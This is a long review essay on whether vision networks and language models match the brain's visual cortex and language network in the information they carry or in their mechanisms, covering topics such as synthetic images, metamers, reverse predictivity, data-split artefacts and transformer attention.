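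For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to get higher brain scores. But Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that alignment with the brain levelled off or fell as networks approached or passed human accuracy.

Even so, different networks learn some of the same features, and IT contains them too. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reduced each of 162 models' representations of object photographs to 50 dimensions and measured how far those dimensions recurred in other models. Models with more of the recurring, or "universal", dimensions predicted IT better (r = 0.74). The IT recordings came from about 300 neurons in two macaques viewing 22,248 images. This is some of the best recent evidence for convergence. If models with different training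 data and tasks learn the same dimensions, and monkeys have them too, the most likely common cause is the visual world.

But two systems can both capture the structure of the visual world without processing it in the same way. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) compared how well vision models and pure language models predicted visual activity in four people and six macaques, using 1,000 captioned photographs. The language models also predicted responses in the visual cortex, and the pattern of results was markedly similar in the two species. Macaques have no language and the language models couldn't process images, so these predictions must have relied on information about what the pictures contained.

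### Driving neurons with synthetic images

A stronger test is to use the network to change what neurons do. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tried this in macaque V4. They used a network to fit an encoding model for each recording site. Then they adjusted the pixels of an image step by step to raise the model's predicted response for a chosen site, and showed the finished image to the monkey.

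The images looked like strange textures. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), a review of such comparisons, reports that the images pushed firing rates 39% above the highest that naturalistic images had produced. This rules out the possibility that the model relied only on coincidences in ordinary photographs, like the brown animals in the earlier example.

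The researchers only partly achieved the harder goal of driving one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and they described their method as "not yet perfect". The experiment is causal evidence that the network carries the information V4 responds to, even well outside the range of natural images. But because it changed the image rather than the circuit, it doesn't show whether V4 extracts that information in the same steps as the network.

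Synthetic images can also reveal differences between models that don't show up in ordinary scores. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made images that exaggerated the features each model predicted an IT neuron would respond to. They found differences between the models, which is a reason to be careful about extending the V4 result to IT.

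*Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes another study of V4, in which Benjamin Cowley and colleagues alternated between recording neurons and training a model on the results, then looked for compact networks that still predicted the neurons' responses. If a small network can do this, most of the millions of parameters in a large one have nothing to do with how V4 works. A compact model also gives researchers a circuit they can inspect and use to form hypotheses about the real one.

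### Psychological experiments that networks fail

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against treating vision networks as models of how people see in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). They argued that most benchmarks use large collections of photographs and never test which features produce a network's good predictions. Psychologists instead run controlled experiments, changing one property of a picture while holding the rest constant. Bowers and colleagues concluded that networks account for almost none of the results from such experiments.

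Nicholas Baker and James Elder ran one such experiment in 2022 with pictures they called "Frankensteins". They cut an object apart and put it back together with all its local features present but in the wrong places. Gadget's *Even smartest AI can’t match human eye* reports that these pictures confused people but not the networks, which suggests that the networks were relying on local features rather than how they fit together. Changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more brain-like did not help, and no network accurately predicted people's judgements from trial to trial. Baker and Elder suspect that networks would need training on a broader range of tasks than naming objects.

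A network could get a high brain score by matching the visual cortex on texture, even if it is nothing like it on shape. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues that this has happened with human brain data. Researchers have widely taken good predictions of that data as a sign that networks and people recognise objects by the same computations.

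The journal published replies alongside the critique by Bowers and colleagues. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of today's networks does not refute the approach. DiCarlo and colleagues asked critics for models that take images as input and for a common scale for comparing them. On this view, the experiments that current networks fail to match are new benchmarks to add.

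Both replies are good defences of a research programme, but they give little support to Cannell, who expects equivalent circuits even from networks that are only vaguely alike. If only some future networks will pass these tests, after researchers have found the right design and training, then good performance isn't enough to produce brain-like vision, and researchers have to engineer it.

One way to tell the models apart is to test them on pictures about which they disagree. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute explains that ordinary images of digits separate the models poorly, because people and models alike nearly always tell a 3 from a 7. Researchers therefore synthesise "controversial" stimuli that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, so that at least one model must be wrong, and then ask people what they see.

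### Model metamers

Researchers can also make revealing images using only one network. Two physically different stimuli are metamers if an observer can't tell them apart, as when two different mixtures of light look the same shade of yellow. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues generated model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activations in a layer of a network as a given natural image. To make a metamer of a bear photograph, for example, they adjusted the pixels of another image until the layer's activations matched those for the bear.

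To recognize objects, a system has to ignore some differences between images, such as differences in fur, lighting and pose between two photographs of bears. If a network ignores the same differences as people, its metamers of a bear should still look like bears to us, even if they look odd in other ways.

*MIT Researchers Discover That Deep Neural Networks Don’t See the World the Way We Do* (Trafton, 2023) reports that most of the models generated images that people could not recognise, and that the same thing happened with networks trained to recognise spoken words. The problem was worst in the late layers, which researchers usually compare with the inferior temporal cortex. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to cause mistakes, made the generated images somewhat more recognisable but did not remove the gap between the models and people.

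An encoding model could easily miss this because it is tested on natural images, which never expose the network's peculiar blind spots.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model can ignore network units that have no counterpart in the brain, so a network full of such units can still score well. In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar therefore reversed the regression, testing how well neurons in macaque IT predict each unit of a network. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against natural, indoor or outdoor scenes. Another 300 pictures were in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. These details come from York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

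When researchers predicted neurons' responses from network units, as is usual, the best networks explained about 50% of the variance. But many of those networks' units could not be predicted from the neurons. Predictions between two monkeys' neurons worked about equally well in both directions, so comparing two visual systems doesn't always produce this asymmetry.

The units that IT could predict also explained behaviour better. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, recorded from 288 sites in two macaques and tested 80 people on the same kind of object discrimination. They compared the tenth of a network's units that best matched IT with the tenth that matched it worst. The best-matched units more accurately predicted how well people and macaques told the objects apart. This held in four networks, including AlexNet and a vision transformer. A network therefore seems to contain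 some units that resemble IT and help explain primate behaviour, and many that do neither.

Muzellec and Kar call the unmatched dimensions "biologically inaccessible", which is a stronger claim than the data support. IT contains many millions of neurons, and some of the missing information could be in cells that the electrodes didn't reach. The comparison between monkeys shows that a few hundred sites are enough to predict other sites in IT, but it can't rule out that IT contains other information.

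Bigger networks may make the problem worse. In the talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reported that increasing a model's capacity improved its predictions of neurons but made the model harder to predict from neurons. This could happen if a richer network covers more of what IT does but also adds features that IT lacks. The result also fits Elmoznino and Bonner's earlier finding that high-dimensional networks get better encoding scores.

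Researchers can reduce the asymmetry by changing how they train a network. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained a network to give matching outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. They added a penalty that controlled how fast the variance falls from a layer's strongest direction of activity to its weaker ones. A steeper fall concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. With the steepest falls they tested, IT explained 29% of the variance in the network's units, up from 12%.

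They also report a combined score, 2FR ÷ (F + R), where F is the variance explained from network to brain and R is the variance explained from brain to network. It rose from about 20% to 31%. With R at 29%, a combined score of 31% implies that F ended at about a third, and the starting figures imply that it had been around half or more. That drop doesn't seem small, though they describe it as modest, and it means the network became more symmetrical partly because it predicted the brain less well.

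Other approaches look more promising. Muzellec's talk also described networks that improved in both directions after training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) compare models with brains in both directions, using the kind of mapping that relates one animal's neurons to another's. Their results favour topographic networks, in which units lie on a simulated sheet and neighbouring units learn to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in the cortex often do. So not every network fails a two-way test, but the test does separate some that look equally good in one direction.

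### Matching a region's relations to other regions

Alignment pattern analysis, the stricter standard that Höfling and colleagues proposed, adds another demand. Activity in V1 resembles activity in V2 more than it resembles activity in an area that responds to faces. A model of V1 should show the same pattern of stronger and weaker matches. The following numbers are invented:

| Compared with this region in another person | V1 of a real brain | Model A | Model B |
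|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Face area | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The two models would score the same on an ordinary benchmark that tested only V1. But the real brain's column has a correlation of almost 1 with Model A's column and −0.69 with Model B's, because Model B matches the face area even better than it matches V1.

Höfling and colleagues did this for 19 visual regions, mostly using representational similarity analysis. The patterns were very consistent from one person to the next. For several regions, including V1, V2 and V3, they also resembled the physical connections between regions found in brain scans of 1,065 other people, which suggests that the patterns reflect something real about how the visual system is organised.

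No model's patterns matched a brain's as well as one brain's patterns matched another's. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns from video, had the best overall scores on the ordinary measures, but its patterns matched poorly for most regions. Its best version's ordinary score was 57% of the brain-to-brain level in V1, but only 34% in the posterior part of IT and 30% in the fusiform face complex.

A network could fail this test even if it computes the same visual features as the brain, because it might mix simple and complex features in a single layer, while the cortex keeps them in separate areas. But to work like V1, a network must also arrange its features as the cortex does, and these models don't.

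### Unusual images

Networks often make more mistakes on pictures unlike their training data, such as sketches or photographs with altered textures. If a high brain score meant that a network had learned to see as people do, networks with high scores should make fewer mistakes on these pictures than networks with low scores.

Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, tested this with 70 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured each network's "effective robustness", which is how much better it does on unusual images than expected from its accuracy on ordinary ones. If networks that score 80% on ordinary photographs typically score 40% on sketches, a network that scores 80% and 50% has an effective robustness of 10 points.

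In V1 and V2, networks that matched the brain better were also more robust to changes in texture, whether the brain data came from natural or synthetic pictures. In V4 and IT, this link appeared only when people in the scanner had viewed synthetic pictures. A network's match with IT on natural photographs, which is what most benchmarks measure, was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would generalise. The evidence is correlational and comes from a conference presentation, but it suggests that natural photographs are poorly suited to revealing differences between networks and IT.

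### Early areas compared with inferior temporal cortex

Networks match the early visual areas more easily than the higher ones, and with less training. Even before training, a convolutional network slides small filters across the image, much as V1 neurons with small receptive fields cover the visual field. *Why brains learn similarly early on, but diverge later* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared networks trained with five learning algorithms, including backpropagation, against human fMRI and macaque recordings. The match was similar across the two species in early visual areas but not in higher ones. In macaque IT, a network already trained on ImageNet matched the recordings far better than the custom-built networks did, which suggests that the quality of training matters more there than the learning rule.

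This weakens one argument for convergence. If much of a network's match with V1 comes from its basic design, the match is poor evidence that learning drives networks and brains to the same solution, and better evidence that they share some structure. Han and colleagues found that networks with built-in V1 properties were clearly the best predictors of V1, which supports the same conclusion.

There is also a little evidence about V1's wiring. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025) used a recurrent network trained to predict its next input. The network predicted the responses of mouse V1 neurons to natural films better than a simple baseline, with noise-corrected correlations of 0.24 and 0.19. It also reproduced the patterns of connection between V1 neurons better than the other models tested. The correlations are low and a mouse is not a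 primate, but matching connections are the kind of evidence needed to support a claim about mechanism. For V1, shared information is well supported, and shared mechanism is plausible for the first steps of filtering an image but not for the whole circuit.

Networks clearly share some of IT's information about what an object is, and this shared information helps to explain behaviour. But current networks seem unlikely to share IT's mechanisms, given the metamers, the Frankensteins and the many network units whose responses cannot be predicted from IT neurons. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, found that IT also represents where an object appears to be, in a form that current networks lack.

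The match also depends on what the monkey is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares recordings from two macaques as they either passively viewed 1,320 images or actively told the objects apart. The 38 networks tested, which were built for object recognition, predicted IT less well during the active task, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They attribute the drop to recurrent processing, the feedback that IT relies on more heavily when the animal has to use what it sees.

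## Do language models work like the brain's language network?

Only people have language, so researchers can't study it by recording from monkeys' neurons, as they did for vision. Most of the evidence comes from fMRI, and much of the rest from epilepsy patients whose surgeons have placed electrodes on the surface of the brain to find where seizures start. This method, electrocorticography (ECoG), is fast enough to track the brain's response to individual words.

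### Finding the language network

The language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many brains together blurs them into their neighbours. Researchers instead find the network in each person separately with a localizer. The person reads ordinary sentences in the scanner, and also lists of made-up words such as "blick" and "florp". Both tasks involve looking at letters and sounding out words, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences count as that person's language network. (Researchers have since run the same contrast on language models, to look for units that respond selectively to language.)

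Brain damage provides separate evidence that the language network is specialised. A large stroke on the left side of the brain can cause global aphasia, the loss of nearly all ability to speak or understand language. Mahowald and colleagues point out that some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles and play chess. These abilities must therefore rely mostly on other parts of the brain.

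Language models also do arithmetic, answer factual questions and write plans, which people do largely outside the language network. Even a perfect match with that network would therefore be evidence only about how a model handles words and sentences, not about whether it reasons as people do.

### The early matches

The most cited comparison, *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), tested 43 models on three existing sets of recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. In the second, five ECoG patients read 52 separate sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

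The best model was GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with about 1.5 billion weights. On the passages, it appeared to explain 100% of the variance up to the noise ceiling. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain responses. Even transformers with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well, which suggested that the design itself was somewhat brain-like. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the human brain".

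Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King reported a similar link in 2022 with far more people. They used fMRI recordings from about 100 people and magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, from 95. A model's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context. They concluded that brains and algorithms "partially converge".

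The same year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues studied the timing of brain activity using ECoG recordings from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Activity before a word began carried information about which word was coming. Activity after the word reflected how surprising it was, defined as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the language model gave to the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprise of 6 bits.

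In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Goldstein's group extended this work by using each layer of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 to predict brain activity at many moments around each word. Deeper layers matched later activity, particularly in Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe.

Deeper layers of a transformer mix in more of the surrounding text, and the cortex presumably needs time to do that too. Any system that gradually combines a word with its context might therefore match the layers in the same order, whatever steps it uses. So the order doesn't show that the brain runs through the model's steps. The model also computes each layer in a different set of units, whereas in the recordings one patch of cortex matched different layers at different moments.

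### Why neighbouring sentences inflate the score

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used, in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* They expanded the work in a 2025 preprint, later published in a journal as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They mainly criticise how Schrimpf's team chose its test sentences.

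Each passage in the first dataset has three or four sentences, and people read one sentence every eight seconds. Schrimpf's team used a "shuffled split", which assigns sentences to the training and test sets at random. Most test sentences therefore had neighbours from the same passage in the training set.

In an invented example, a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage about beekeeping are 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, compared with an average of 0 over the whole experiment. The third sentence goes into the test set and the other three into the training set. A program whose only information about a sentence is which passage it comes from can predict the third response by averaging the other three, which gives 1.1, close to the real 0.9.

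The trick fails under a contiguous split, where the whole passage goes into the test set. The program then has no responses to the beekeeping passage in its training data, so it can do no better than predict 0.

Brain responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other for several reasons. The blood-oxygen signal is slow, so the response to one sentence overlaps with the response to the next. A person's attention also drifts. Neighbouring sentences share a topic too, so some of the similarity does come from language.

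A language model's activations can serve as passage labels, even though the model isn't given any. The researchers gave GPT2-XL each sentence together with the earlier sentences of its passage, so the beekeeping sentences are likely to produce activations that are similar to each other and different from those for other passages. Each layer produces 1,600 numbers per sentence, while the two experiments in this dataset contained only 384 and 243 sentences, so the regression has more than enough adjustable weights to identify the passage.

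To measure the effect, the critics built a model that contains no language. It gives similar codes to neighbouring sentences and unrelated codes to different passages. With shuffled splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues calculate that it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 50% in the separate sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. With contiguous splits, the model scored zero, as its design guarantees, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

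The inflation is also uneven, so it can distort comparisons, such as those used to decide which layer of a model is most brain-like. On the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best with contiguous splits. Layers that scored higher with one method tended to score lower with the other, with a correlation between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the researchers summarised each sentence's activations.

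### What remains after a fair split

The next question is what GPT2-XL's remaining score consists of. Feghhi and colleagues started with two very simple properties of the passages: the number of words in each sentence and its position in the passage. They then added fixed word codes, which give "mouse" the same numbers whether it means an animal or a computer device. After that came codes for word senses and for sentence structure. Averaged over the two passage experiments, the results with contiguous splits were:

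| Used to predict the brain | Share of raw variance explained |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 2.2% |
| The same, plus fixed word codes | 3.2% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 3.5% |
| GPT2-XL alone | 3.4% |
| Everything together | 3.8% |

Sentence length, position and a list of word meanings therefore predict most of what GPT2-XL predicts in this dataset. The model adds only a little more.

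The table also casts doubt on the claim that GPT2-XL reached the noise ceiling. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) uses a ceiling of 0.32 for recordings from the same source, which would make about 10% of the variance explainable. GPT2-XL's 3.4% would then be about a third of the explainable variance, rather than all of it. This estimate is rough because Parra selected different voxels.

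In all three datasets, position and word counts accounted for more than 98% of the brain activity that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. Random weights are enough to carry this information because one step in the network adds a small positive amount to the activations for each word, so the total over a sentence grows with its length. The untrained models' scores are therefore not evidence that transformers have a brain-like design.

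Simple properties can still be relevant to language, though. In the dataset of separate sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Word position predicts this rise well, but the brain may be tracking the growing meaning rather than counting words. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't separate these possibilities. Their results make the three datasets poor evidence of a deep resemblance, but don't rule one out.

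### Replies to the critique

Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist and co-author of Goldstein's 2022 study, reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He called the critics "unequivocally correct" about certain mistakes in earlier work, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He spot-checked other papers and found that most had used contiguous splits, including those by Caucheteux and King and by Goldstein's group. The published critique likewise found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets.

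Nastase also thinks the three datasets are unusual. They cover ten people at most, and two of them use short or isolated texts that may reveal little of a language model's strengths. Another problem he raises is that the localizer selects voxels that respond strongly to all sentences, whereas an encoding model needs voxels whose responses differ between sentences. Some of the most informative voxels may therefore lie outside the selected area.

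The critics reply that responses in the language network do vary reliably between sentences, but concede that simple properties such as position may have an unusual advantage there. The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets. That seems right, because a failure to replicate a result in ten people reading short passages is weak evidence about a hundred people, or about someone who has listened to hours of stories.

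Parra replied differently, by comparing 19 models with six people's responses to 243 sentences from the passage dataset. The correlations remained when Parra compressed each person's roughly 200,000 fMRI measurements per sentence to 50 components, so the large number of measurements did not produce them. Two other measures of similarity, centred kernel alignment and one that compares the geometry of the two sets of responses, also showed a match. The three models trained on protein sequences instead of text scored 0.03 or less, while the text models scored between 0.23 and 0.65.

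The protein models are a useful control because they show that not just any trained transformer will match the brain. But none of these checks addresses the problem of neighbouring sentences. Compressing the recordings doesn't make neighbours less alike, and a network that has never learned English is unlikely to detect that two sentences share a topic. Parra describes five 80/20 splits into training and test data but doesn't say whether sentences from one passage stayed together. Most of the models scored best in their final layers, which looks more like the shuffled pattern than the contiguous one, but this is at most weak evidence that passages were split up.

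Parra also found that scores fell by up to 0.4 when the models lost their information about word order. This could mean that the match depends on sentence structure, or that the models lost an easy way to represent sentence length.

A more sceptical preprint, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), applied stricter checks. None of the tested models' representations passed, and control variables explained the apparent successes. The preprint has a single author, so its findings need independent confirmation.

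### Text models that predict speech areas

The word-length example from The Transmitter showed that a text-only model can match the auditory cortex for a trivial reason.

Subba Reddy Oota, Mariya Toneva and colleagues examined this more fully in a 2024 paper, *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*. They removed low-level properties of the text and speech from the models' activations, then compared the activations with fMRI recordings again. The text models matched early sensory areas less well than before but still predicted activity in the later language areas. Models trained on speech still matched the early auditory areas but could no longer predict activity in the language areas.

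The test strengthens the case for text models in the language areas, because low-level properties could not explain the whole match there.

Which model fits brain data better can also depend on the brain region. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022) compared small versions of GPT-2 with LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. A four-layer GPT-2 fit the brain data better around Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex, but the LSTM fit better in most of the language network. Averaging over the whole brain could easily have hidden this difference.

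### Changing the sentences

In vision, the strongest evidence came from using networks to design images that drove neurons. Greta Tuckute and colleagues tried something similar for language in 2024, in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They recorded fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and used GPT2-XL to build an encoding model of them. They then searched a large collection of text for new sentences that the model predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses, and showed these to new participants.

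As predicted, the "drive" sentences raised activity in the language network by about 86% over ordinary sentences, and the "suppress" sentences lowered it by about 98%. Both the sentences and the people were new, so a model that had only learned which sentences were neighbours in the first experiment could not have predicted this.

Surprise and grammatical form largely explained the results. The network responded weakly to plain, predictable sentences and more strongly to unusual ones. However, the encoding model predicted only a single number for each sentence, how hard the network works on it. The same sentences can be demanding for two systems that process them in different ways. Like the synthetic images in V4, the sentences are therefore stronger evidence for shared information than for a shared mechanism.

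### Changing the model

Researchers can also intervene on the model. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) asked whether a language model gets worse at language if it stops matching the brain. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, with fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show.

They gave each model two output stages and trained it further. One stage continued to predict words, while the other learned to predict the fMRI recordings from the model's activations. A method called gradient reversal changed the rest of the network to make the information useful for predicting the recordings harder to extract. This produced a "brain-misaligned" model that still predicted words about as well as before.

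The control models went through the same training with the fMRI images in scrambled order, so they stayed aligned with the brain. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if both were equally good at predicting words and the misaligned one was significantly worse at predicting brain activity. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants had such a pair.

They then tested whether simple classifiers could read linguistic information from each model's activations, using more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Overall, the misaligned models did significantly worse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the match. Averaged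 over all the models, the losses in individual areas such as grammar were not significant.

A third set of models, trained to match the brain better, beat the controls in every setting. They didn't always beat the original models, so some of their advantage over the controls may have come from the extra training making the controls worse.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language tasks. This is good evidence that the match isn't entirely due to sentence length or scanner drift. But brain activity during reading reflects grammar and meaning, so removing the information that predicts it will probably remove some grammar and meaning too. A model would then get worse at language whether or not it uses that information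 as the brain does.

The scrambled control doesn't settle this because scrambled recordings contain almost nothing consistent for the procedure to remove. A better control would remove the same amount of linguistic information without reducing the match with the brain.

### Is next-word prediction the reason for the match?

If the brain also learns by predicting words, this could explain why language models match it, as Schrimpf's team and Cannell both proposed.

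People do seem to predict words to some extent. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, note that many studies have found electrical signals in the brain that change when a word is surprising or doesn't fit its sentence. Goldstein's recordings of brain activity before a word also suggest prediction, but after "peanut butter and", activity that still reflects "peanut butter" could help a regression guess "jelly" even if the brain had predicted nothing. Neighbouring sentences cause the same problem on a larger scale. The response to surprise is stronger evidence of prediction, although a surprising word may simply take more effort to fit into the sentence once it arrives.

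A further claim is that networks match the brain *because* both learn to predict the next word. If so, models trained on next-word prediction should match the brain better than similar models trained on something else. In the original results, GPT-style models did beat BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for GPT-style models when they used contiguous splits and chose activations fairly. Much of the gap had come from taking each sentence's activations only from its last token, which handicaps BERT-style models. Recurrent networks also did about as well as transformers.

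Models that predict words better should also match the brain better. On the three original datasets, this link vanished once the researchers left out the models that give each word a fixed code. But in other datasets, Caucheteux and King found the link in about 100 people, and Antonello and Huth found it in a few people who each listened to five hours of stories. Pasquiou's team found it among models of the same design but not between designs. Caucheteux and King also found that during training, a model's word predictions can keep improving after its match with the brain has stopped rising.

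Even a reliable link would have another explanation. Antonello and Huth suggest that predicting words forces a network to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and that the brain needs such features too. Learning to translate or answer questions might lead a network to similar features. This account fits the finding that GPT2-XL's middle layers match the brain best with contiguous splits. If the model and the brain shared prediction itself, the layers closest to the output, where the model settles on the next word, should match the brain best.

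Language models trained only to predict text also explain some brain responses badly. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for patterns in these responses, recorded while people read or listened to stories, and found two main themes: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about the physical world. Training GPT2-XL further on these subjects improved its match with the brain. GPT2-XL is a weak model by current standards, so the gaps may be smaller in newer ones. The study also used only stories, which are full of people and their feelings.

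Shared next-word prediction is therefore consistent with the data, but nobody has shown that it causes the match. A direct test would train networks of the same design on the same text with different training objectives, then compare them on long brain recordings, with whole stories held out for testing. For now, there is good evidence that language models and the language network share information about what words mean, and fair evidence that they share some information about sentence structure and context. There is very little evidence that they turn words into meanings by the same steps.

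## Do networks learn and remember by the same mechanisms as the brain?

Cannell thinks engineers have rediscovered the brain's own mechanisms, which would make the matches in vision and language easy to explain. He pairs rectified units, normalisation and attention with mechanisms in the brain, and *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* also likens residual layers to repeated processing in the cortex. Researchers can check these claims about mechanism by comparing the operations directly, without an encoding model.

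### Rectified units and normalisation

Rectified units output zero when the sum of their inputs is negative. A neuron's firing rate behaves roughly like this over part of its range, because it can't fall below zero and it rises once the input passes a threshold. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. One activation could represent that rate, though not the timing of individual spikes. Spiking is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in mechanism than of a difference in the information represented.

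A rectified unit resembles a neuron mostly in its output, since it takes a whole network to imitate one neuron. Imitating a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, took a network with seven layers of 128 units, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*. Much of the extra computation happens in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs and combine them before they reach the cell body. Engineers have also moved away from the rectified unit. Many language models now use smoother functions that let small negative values through, although a neuron's firing rate can't be negative.

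Normalisation is a better match between networks and the brain. In the visual cortex, the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down each neuron's response. A simplified version of the standard model is x ÷ (σ + total), where x is the neuron's own input, σ is a constant and the total is the summed input to the neuron and its neighbours. If σ is 10 and two neurons receive inputs of 8 and 2, they respond at 0.40 and 0.10. If stronger light makes both inputs ten times larger, they respond at 0.73 and 0.18. Both responses grow by less than a factor of two, and the first is still four times the second.

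Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts a layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. This is similar to normalisation in the brain, but it covers the whole layer rather than a neighbourhood of neurons, and engineers adopted it to keep training stable. Many image recognisers instead use batch normalisation, which takes averages over a batch of unrelated training images. The brain has no obvious way to do this because it sees one scene at a time.

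### Residual layers and feedback

A residual layer adds its result, F(x), to its input, x, and passes the sum to the next layer. If every layer used the same F, a 100-layer network would do exactly what one layer with a feedback loop does in 100 steps. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio made this argument in 2016 and found that residual networks that reused the same weights performed about as well as ordinary ones. But ordinary residual networks learn a different F for each layer, so they aren't equivalent to one layer with a feedback loop.

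Antikythera's *Ourselves* points out that any feedforward network can be rewritten as a recurrent one, and calls the rewriting little more than "notational sleight of hand". The rewriting can't show that the cortex works this way. But the cortex does need some alternative to great depth, because neurons are slow and a signal often has time to cross only a few synapses before the animal has to react. Loops would allow the cortex to make a quick guess and then improve it. A few cycles might be enough to detect a cat in the bushes, and a few more to tell a house cat from a tiger.

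There is some evidence from monkeys that feedback affects the information in the brain's response as well as the mechanism that produces it. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues found that the information needed to identify an object appeared in inferior temporal cortex about 30 milliseconds later for images on which feedforward networks performed poorly. A network without feedback may therefore match only the early part of the response.

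Language models have moved away from the brain in their use of recurrence. Ohmae and Ohmae (2025), in *The brain-AI convergence*, argue that brains and AI have arrived at similar computations, but acknowledge that engineers replaced recurrent language networks with transformers largely because transformers run faster on graphics chips. Cannell also accepts that transformers give up recurrence, and expected AI to need more of it. Models that write out their reasoning before answering regain some recurrence, because they read their own output as new input. But this feedback passes through words, whereas feedback in the cortex carries the activity of many neurons and returns within tens of milliseconds.

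### Attention as a memory lookup

*Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) uses a prediction task to show what attention does. A model starts at a location with a cat, then steps north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and finally west. It has to predict what is there. The answer is the cat, because the four steps lead back to the start.

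Attention can find the answer as follows:

1. For each earlier observation, store a key and a value. In this task the key is a code for the position and the value is the animal.
2. Compute a query, which is the code for the present position.
3. Score each key by its similarity to the query, multiplying the two codes number by number and adding up the products. Suppose that the cat's key scores 4 and the others score 1.
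4. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. The cat's weight is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 3e¹), or 0.87, and the others get about 0.04 each.
5. Output the weighted average of the values, which is mostly "cat".

An ordinary language model computes its queries, keys and values from the words of the text and their order, and training determines what goes into each.

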